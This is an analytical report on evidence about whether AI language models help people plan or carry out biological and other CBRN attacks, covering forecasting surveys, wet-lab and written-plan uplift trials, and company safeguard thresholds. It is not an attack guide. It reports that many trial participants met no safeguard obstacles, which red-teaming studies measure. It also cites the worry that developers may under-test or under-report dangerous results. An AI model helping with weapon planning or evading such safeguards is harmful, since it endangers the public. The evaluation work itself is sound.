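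The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey published in July 2025, quantifies how much a test score might matter. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

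The median expert's first estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other twelve abilities in the survey raised the estimate by a similar amount. Most participants expected models to match the best virology team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

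Taken together, these findings do not show that experts now think the annual risk is 1.5%. Someone who expects an AI capability after 2030, but is asked to imagine it in early 2026, is imagining a world in which AI in general has advanced much faster than expected. Part of the increase in estimated risk may reflect that broader progress rather than the danger of a model that is good at virology questions.

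The other reason is that Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after o3's result had become public, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though their definition also covered outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The median reached only 0.7% on the assumption that models made laboratory success five times as common, which should be more worrying than any written test result. The comparison is loose because the groups contained different people, but it suggests that the earlier group's fivefold increase in estimated risk came partly from how hard the test seemed before a model had passed it.

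The survey also included a separate scenario with safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place, which would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. These safeguards were demanding. Companies would have to protect the most advanced models against jailbreaks and keep their parameters private, and major economies would legally require firms that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes that all of these measures are in place and work, so it does not show how much a chatbot filter alone would reduce the risk.

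### Objections from Epoch AI and from biologists

In June 2025, Epoch AI published an analysis of the companies' tests that criticized nearly all of them. Automatically marked written questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One widely used set, for example, consists of published protocols with errors inserted for the model to find, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI rated the Virology Capabilities Test well above the others.

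Outsiders can't assess the remaining tests because companies publish so little about them. Keeping dangerous details secret makes sense, but withholding basic facts such as the range of possible scores is harder to justify. Epoch AI added that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less than they find, since a worrying result obliges them to add safeguards that interfere with their products. A company that announces a worrying result despite this incentive is somewhat more credible, but the lack of such announcements from other companies is not reassuring.

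Biologists' objections are mostly about the gap between answering a question and producing a working virus. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a dangerous agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Epoch AI divides tacit knowledge into physical skill, such as a practised hand, and unwritten know-how. Written tests and plan-writing trials can assess only the know-how. They also don't show whether a person could get hold of a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

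Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of cold war weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. If one answer in ten is wrong, a beginner may base the next month's work on an error that an expert would notice. A model could therefore outscore every virologist and still be less useful to a novice than a colleague who is right less often but knows when to be unsure.

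These objections weaken the inference from a high score to a real danger, but they don't show that the danger is absent. Epoch AI doubted that physical skill is as decisive as the firmest sceptics believe, because virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses don't consider it the main obstacle. It concluded that Anthropic had been largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 study of practical skill in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than many people claim.

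The study had eight participants and easy tasks, so it is weak evidence, and it could either raise or lower concern. If beginners can manage laboratory work with a search engine, attacks are easier than sceptics suppose, but a chatbot also can't add as much help.

### The cost of waiting for proof

The companies argued that they could not wait for the question to be settled before adding safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain Opus 4 posed severe risks but had not been able to rule them out. Fortune (2025) quoted a similar defence of OpenAI's decision, that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

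Precautionary safeguards can be justified even when a model is probably harmless. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. Then safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the hypothetical group of 100 models, a model with a low score has a 3% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it without safeguards would be justified. A model with a high score has a 28% chance, which is enough to require them.

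The same arithmetic can justify almost any precaution. An epidemic might be thousands of times as bad as inconveniencing some biology students. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of an epidemic is above 0.1%. By that reasoning, even models with low scores should have them, and the tests are no longer needed. The argument is more convincing for narrow filters, which are a small burden on legitimate users, than for withholding a model altogether, which would also deprive people of its benefits to medicine.

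Proof also takes a long time to arrive. The nonprofit Active Site took six months to publish its laboratory trial with 153 novices, which found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025, and in that time developers released four new models with better biological abilities. Anthropic gave another reason for moving early: it wanted to find the faults in its protections before it depended on them. Neither reason makes the danger more probable. When a company switches on its strongest biological safeguards, this mainly means that its tests could no longer show that the model was safe without them.

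SecureBio has drawn a similar lesson about its own work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully" expands what people could do to cause harm.

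## The 2025 wet-lab trial with 153 novices

A model's high score on a virology exam doesn't show that a beginner could use its knowledge in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested this in a wet lab (a physical biology laboratory). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in building a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

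The result surprised most of the experts who tried to predict it. It is the best direct evidence so far that 2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But only nine people in the whole trial finished, so it is much weaker evidence about whether the models helped by a smaller amount.

### Five tasks in a fully stocked laboratory

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Staff taught them laboratory safety but no biology. For each task, they received a goal and a list of supplies that included irrelevant items, and had to work out the procedure themselves. They could make as many attempts as time allowed.

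The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus inside cells, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, and participants didn't carry the product of one task into the next. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the stand-in virus can't replicate naturally and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

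Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. The model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added when it came out in August. Refusals had made RAND's null result hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the null result in this trial because the developers' safety filters were off.

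The trial was also more rigorous than the earlier ones. An independent statistician randomly assigned people to groups, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core sequence as their main outcome before the sessions began, so there was no dispute like the one over OpenAI's 50 comparisons. One of the funders, an industry body for AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

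### Who finished, and how far the others got

| Task | Internet only | With models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% (42) | 68.8% (53) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% (14) | 15.6% (12) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% (9) | 18.2% (14) | 0.19 |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% (59) | 81.8% (63) | 0.33 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% (5) | 10.4% (8) | 0.29 |

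None of the p-values is below 0.05. They come from one-sided tests, which can detect whether the models helped but not whether they hindered.

Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). That result is significant only because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks, on the grounds that each measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. The models probably helped with cell culture, but the evidence is not strong.

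Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks down into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts look more decisive than they are, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in one group start well, that group leads on several steps at once. An analysis based on the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

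Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the full core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less trustworthy than their preregistered test, but it uses far more of the data. The estimates suggest that AI probably gave a modest benefit and almost certainly did not make success several times as likely.

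Success at the tasks seems to have depended heavily on the person. In the internet group, 14 people completed the cloning task, 9 produced the virus, and 5 did both. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, only one or two people would have done both. Participants who scored higher on a non-verbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Within the model group, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed.

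### How much the null result should change an estimate

Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core sequence. With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had much less statistical power than planned.

The researchers recalculated the trial's power afterwards, in terms of odds ratios. The odds of finishing are the number of people who finish divided by the number who don't, or 5 to 71 in the internet group. An odds ratio of 2 means that models double those odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to 17.4%.

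With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Doubling the odds of completion would produce only nine or ten on average, so the trial would usually miss an effect of that size.

If models double the odds of finishing, the chance of a null result like this is 64%, compared with about 95% if they make no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so someone who began by thinking a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 40%.

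That calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The actual counts are stronger evidence, because twelve completions in the model group would also have been a null result but would have suggested a benefit much more than four do. If the true completion rate without models is exactly 6.6%, the chance of seeing four completions among 77 people is about 18% if models make no difference and 2% if they double the odds, so the likelihood ratio falls to 0.12.

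The internet group's 6.6% completion rate comes from only five people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If it is 3% and the internet group was lucky, then doubling the odds with models would give a rate of about 6%, or four or five completions among 77 people, which matches the trial's result. Treating 6.6% as certain rules out this explanation and so exaggerates the evidence against a benefit from models.

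A fairer calculation takes the nine completions as given and considers only how they split between the groups. If models make no difference, about half should fall in the model group, and the chance of exactly four is one in four. If models double the odds, about two thirds should fall there, and the chance of exactly four is one in ten. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.42. Hong and colleagues did not publish any of these ratios, but they can be calculated from the published counts and power figures. The table also gives the ratios for tripled odds.

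| Basis of the calculation | Likelihood ratio for doubled odds | An initial 50% becomes | Likelihood ratio for tripled odds | An initial 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the result was not significant | 0.67 | 40% | 0.28 | 22% |
| The counts, with the rate without models unknown | 0.42 | 30% | 0.16 | 14% |
| The counts, with that rate fixed at 6.6% | 0.12 | 11% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The middle row is the most reasonable. In that row, the trial is moderate evidence against a doubling and fairly strong evidence against a tripling. Neither calculation is evidence against a gain of 30% or 40%, which the pooled analysis suggests is the most likely size.

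### Why the models helped so little

Joe Torres, a leader of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later study of the participants' chats and notebooks shows how much these wrong answers may have mattered.

In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before doing any bench work. They made this choice on a computer, where a model ought to be useful. Hong and colleagues reported that 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggests that most failures were due to a lack of practical skill.

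Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, came to a different conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people started the bench work with a plan that could have succeeded. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

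The 41% is probably too high for the whole group. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the result, and newer models can correct it. If all 60 people had started with a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Even on this optimistic assumption, about two thirds of the people with models would have failed at the cloning task alone.

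Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that a demonstration conveys practical skill better than text does. Between the second week and the last, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, also found problems with the advice. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

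On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the group with the model and two from the other group. Even if the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the final totals do not measure what people could do by themselves.

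Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more by watching participants. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers concluded that such studies should focus on how models help or mislead people rather than on statistical significance. That makes sense for designing safeguards, but estimating risk also requires knowing how large the benefit is, and ten people are too few to measure it.

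The Los Alamos task was also too easy to show much of a benefit, since most people eventually managed it without the model. Active Site's core sequence was too hard to show one, since hardly anyone finished it. An uplift trial is most informative when the task is hard enough for help to matter but not so hard that nearly everyone fails even with help.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the outcome. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions for the share of participants who would complete the core sequence.

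| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed. Their two medians imply that models would make success only a third more likely, which is close to the benefit Hong and colleagues estimated in their pooled analysis, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to conclude that the virologists knew least about what the models could do.

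The result lowered estimates of the danger only slightly. The median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best lowered theirs from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The starting figure of 0.3% is puzzling. The median expert in the July 2025 survey had put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best virologists on a written test, and the institute had by then reported that o3 did.

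The two surveys asked different people, and estimates in the later survey varied so widely that a slightly different group of forecasters could have given a noticeably different median. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental outbreaks, such as laboratory leaks, which a beginner's access to a chatbot does little to affect. By the time of the later survey, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced stronger safeguards, which may have offset some of the concern about better models.

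The later group's answers to hypothetical questions suggest another explanation. That group put the risk at 1.3% if half the participants in a trial like Active Site's completed the core tasks. The earlier group had given a similar figure for the risk if a model passed a written test. Forecasters may have treated the test as a sign that models could make beginners capable in the laboratory, then become less impressed when a model passed it and they saw no such change. To test this explanation, the institute would have to ask the same people both questions.

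### What the trial means for the risk

Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, discusses it in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. He thinks the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. He also values the internet group's result, because experts had disagreed about how well beginners could do without AI. That baseline will make it easier to interpret a later trial if it finds, for example, that models raise completion rates by 15 percentage points.

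The conditions support his reading. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and no need to hide their work. They also averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, where 100 is typical. Even so, 94% did not complete the core sequence. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and then work with a more difficult virus.

The modest benefit in the pooled analysis would not change the overall risk much. Righetti's earlier model put the annual chance of a small group deliberately starting an epidemic at 0.15%, with an upper end of 1.4%. If AI multiplied the number of people able to build a virus by 1.42, and the newcomers were as inclined to attack as those already able, the risk would rise to about 0.21%, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in his estimate.

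The people most likely to use AI in a biological attack may not be beginners, which is one reason to doubt the reassuring reading. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, previous experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but nearly all the participants had so little experience that the trial could hardly have detected one.

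This objection limits what the trial covers but does not reverse its result. The usual argument for alarm is that AI will give dangerous abilities to large numbers of ordinary people, and the trial tested roughly that group. People with some training are fewer, and some could already do part of the work without AI. Testing whether models help them would require another trial, which Righetti expects to be harder to run because researchers would have to recruit experts and, for studies of new weapons, decide what counts as success.

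The participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells could help a model identify the problem. A determined attacker would have more time to learn. However, participants who uploaded more images or had longer conversations were not clearly more successful, which is some evidence against this objection. But struggling participants may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit from using the models more.

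The effects of wrong answers and unskilled use are also hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written requests, which beginners write more often. Righetti similarly says that a trial measures the model's ability together with people's ability to use it. If newer models cope better with vague questions, beginners could get more help without becoming more skilled.

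The most serious problem with using the trial as evidence about the present is that developers have released many newer models since it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found in the transcripts. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would show more benefit, but correct advice about a cloning problem does not mean that beginners can complete the entire sequence.

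After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. They predicted that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how quickly models improve on written tests, though the trial shows that such improvement need not carry over to lab work.

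SecureBio's scientists dispute that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results give them some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that people had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The cloning and virus production results support the opposite view, because more than four in five people failed at each task, with or without models.

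A new trial could test these claims, but as of November 2026 no one appears to have published a completed repeat with 2026 models. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the experiment. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions early-stage wet-lab trials, but the company's completed trial for Beam involved only written plans.

A repeat of the same size would also be too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing. If 6.6% of participants without models again finished, researchers would need about 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that effect, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. They would need fewer if they allowed more time or chose somewhat easier tasks, so that more people finished.

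Righetti thinks people able to run such a trial are harder to find than funding. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, but it took a team of four more than a year. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because effective filters take months to build.

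That schedule would leave some models in use for months before anyone knew how much they helped beginners. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. He does not apply this argument to releases the developer can't reverse.

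## Human trials of written plans and problem-solving in 2026

The volunteers in Active Site's 2025 trial got little help from AI models with laboratory work. Other researchers have tested people on written tasks, which don't require them to make the advice work in a lab. Their results, published in 2026, range from a large gain on biology questions to no clear gain on plans for biological attacks. Some of these trials also include people with doctorates in biology, whom Active Site left out and who may be more dangerous to help.

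### Novices on eight sets of biology problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long computing task, either with or without models. Time limits ran from 1.5 to 13 hours. People with models could switch between several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

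Novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a little more than three times as high. The main result was reported as 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gain sound somewhat larger than it was.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists. On a similar test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the fourth, molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

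The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions while the experts had 15 to 30. But the extra time can't explain the whole result, because the novices without models had the same 90-minute limit and did far worse.

The novices' low starting point explains more of the gain. Random guessing on a question with five true-or-false statements gets all five right 3% of the time, so novices with only the internet did little better than guessing on the virology test. SecureBio designed the test so that web searches wouldn't answer it, and almost any tool with some knowledge of virology would therefore produce a large gain. A real attacker would also face many problems that a search engine can solve, and a model would help less with those.

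On a long virology design task, people with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, which Zhang and colleagues suggest turned the task from finding the right literature into interpreting it. If so, much of the help models gave elsewhere was in finding and digesting sources, which is less useful to someone who already has the right paper. The evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the task and its instructions were accidentally missing a required part.

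#### Why the models did better by themselves

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone outscored novices using models. In molecular biology, it scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. One apparent exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. That exception is doubtful because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online.

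The novices seem to have given up correct answers by second-guessing them. According to their notes, 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when two disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

This gap can be read as reassuring, since a model's exam score overstates how much it helps a beginner. It can also be read as a warning, because the gap could close without better models if people learned to trust the ones they have. The warning is weaker than it looks, because deferring to a model is a good strategy on a test, where a wrong answer does no harm, but can set the work back in a laboratory. These novices were also bad at telling which answers were wrong, a weakness Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with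 35% for those without.

The participants used roughly the same generation of models as Active Site's volunteers, so newer models can't explain why one trial found a large benefit and the other found no significant benefit. The people and tasks differed, but the most likely reason is the difference between answering a question and completing an experiment. The molecular biology scores are also consistent with Active Site's records, in which Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people began their cloning work with the wrong pieces of DNA.

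#### The 89.6% figure

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use.

That conclusion goes too far. The figure comes from notes that participants wrote after their tasks, which a language model sorted into categories. Participants didn't have to say whether a safeguard had got in the way, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't complain about it was counted as having had no difficulty. The sorting also looks unreliable, because it identified refusals by a model in the notes of 25% of participants working with models and 22% of those working without any.

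Most of the study's questions were about laboratory problems that a legitimate student might ask about, and safeguards aimed at weapons are not supposed to block those. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology task without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. The study is good evidence that the safeguards of 2025 left expert biological knowledge open to novices, but much weaker evidence that they would have let through a request for help with a weapon.

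### Amazon's trial of attack plans

Amazon tested something closer to an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked whether an unreleased model helped people with a little scientific training to write better plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. (A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation without a nuclear explosion.)

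More than 2,000 people registered. For most of the weapon types, the researchers accepted only people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They ended up with 527 usable "red teams", elsewhere called participants, though the group sizes they list add up to 531. People appear to have worked individually. By either count, the trial was about five times as large as OpenAI's in 2024.

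One group spent a six-hour day writing a plan with only the internet, then returned for four hours to revise it with the model. A second group wrote a plan with only the internet and did not return. A third had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues measured the model's help with new plans by comparing the third group's work with the first-day work of the other two. They measured its help with revision by comparing the first group's second version with its first.

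Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They rated each stage's accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated probabilities such as the stage's chance of success.

#### The rule for material uplift

The researchers set their rule in advance. A model gives "material uplift" for a type of weapon if at least one measure meets both of these conditions:

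1. The improvement is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, the same correction that caused the dispute over OpenAI's trial.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's scale, which means about one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability.

Both conditions must hold for new and revised plans. The second condition is sensible because in a large enough trial, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

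Only radiological weapons met the rule. The table also gives two supporting measures. The first is how often experts rated the model's instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The second is how likely experts thought plans written or revised with the model were to result in successful delivery. The table shows this likelihood beside a threshold based on how often known plots of that type had got that far.

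| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Bar from past plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical row shows that the quality of instruction is a poor guide to its effect. Experts rated the teaching as expert-level in more than two thirds of cases, but the plans did not improve enough to meet the rule. Good explanations may have repeated what participants could find for themselves, or participants may have failed to use them.

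The thresholds based on past plots are harder to justify. They are lowest where earlier plotters did worst, so the threshold is 55% for a chemical weapon but only 7% for a radiological one. The radiological plans would have failed the chemical threshold and narrowly missed the biological one. Passing a threshold is also not evidence of uplift, because it involves no comparison with people who lacked the model.

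#### How another rule would have changed the result

Different rules applied to the same data would have supported very different headlines.

| Rule | Types of weapon flagged |
|---|---|
| Expert-level instruction in at least 10% of cases | All four |
| A gain in either new or revised plans | Radiological, and probably chemical |
| A significant gain of 10% of the scale in both (the rule used) | Radiological |
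| The same, but with a clearly larger gain | Probably none |

Chemical plans are a borderline case because using the model to revise them improved them on practical measures, such as avoiding detection, but using it to write them from scratch did not. The last row is a guess based on Gupta and colleagues' description of the radiological result as slightly above the threshold. An advocate of tighter regulation could correctly report that the model taught at expert level about every type of weapon, and a sceptic could correctly report that it gave no material help with three of the four.

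Requiring a gain in both new and revised plans avoids relying on the comparison of revised plans alone, which would be unsafe because no group revised its plan without the model. People who get four more hours and a fresh look at their work will usually improve it anyway, so some of the apparent benefit may have nothing to do with the model. For at least one type of weapon, the two comparisons also showed significant changes in opposite directions. The requirement might still seem too strict, since an attacker who gets real help with a new plan has no need to revise an old one.

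The trial is fair evidence against a large effect on biological plans but weak evidence against a modest one. About 49 people wrote new biological plans with the model and 90 without it. If the researchers corrected for 30 measures, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a moderate benefit (half a standard deviation) on any given measure. A benefit spread across many measures would have had more chances to show up. The trial also tested a single model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants could choose among the leading ones.

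After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues say that a retest by the same method found the model below the thresholds. They give no scores or group sizes for the retest, so the result is hard to judge. A result only slightly above a threshold could fall below it by chance. If the improvement came from refusals and filters, anyone who gets around them can still use the model's knowledge. Amazon did find the problem in its own product, delay wider release until it had acted, and publish the finding.

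### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Most trials so far have recruited beginners. In early 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not make generally available, with people who had doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or defence.

In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Those with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, since even the best had two critical failures. All but two participants had at least four.

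These averages are noisy because the groups were small. In an earlier trial, people with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those with its successor, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. A difference of one failure between models therefore means little. The drop of 2.3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is more likely to be real.

The improvement could matter even though everyone's success rate was zero. The table shows how often a protocol would contain no failures if a writer were equally likely to fail at each of the 18 points and the failures were independent.

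| Average critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (the level Anthropic would consider notable) | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60% |

On these assumptions, a flawless protocol is 27 times as likely with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, but a trial with 12 people would still almost certainly produce none. Another improvement of the same size would raise the chance of a flawless protocol to roughly one in eight. These percentages aren't literal estimates, because real failures aren't independent and some of the 18 points are probably much harder than the rest. The general pattern is more reliable. When every step has to be right, success can stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes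 as difficult for experts.

In a second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic reported no comparison group. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out that it wouldn't work.

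### The June 2026 judgement on Mythos 5

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 and concludes that it does not cross CB-2. The company called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

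The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires a model to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The company thought Mythos 5 was too weak at generating original ideas and recovering from serious errors to do that. But it also thought the model could help an expert team develop a new biological weapon faster and with a materially higher chance of success, and might already replace a top specialist in a few areas.

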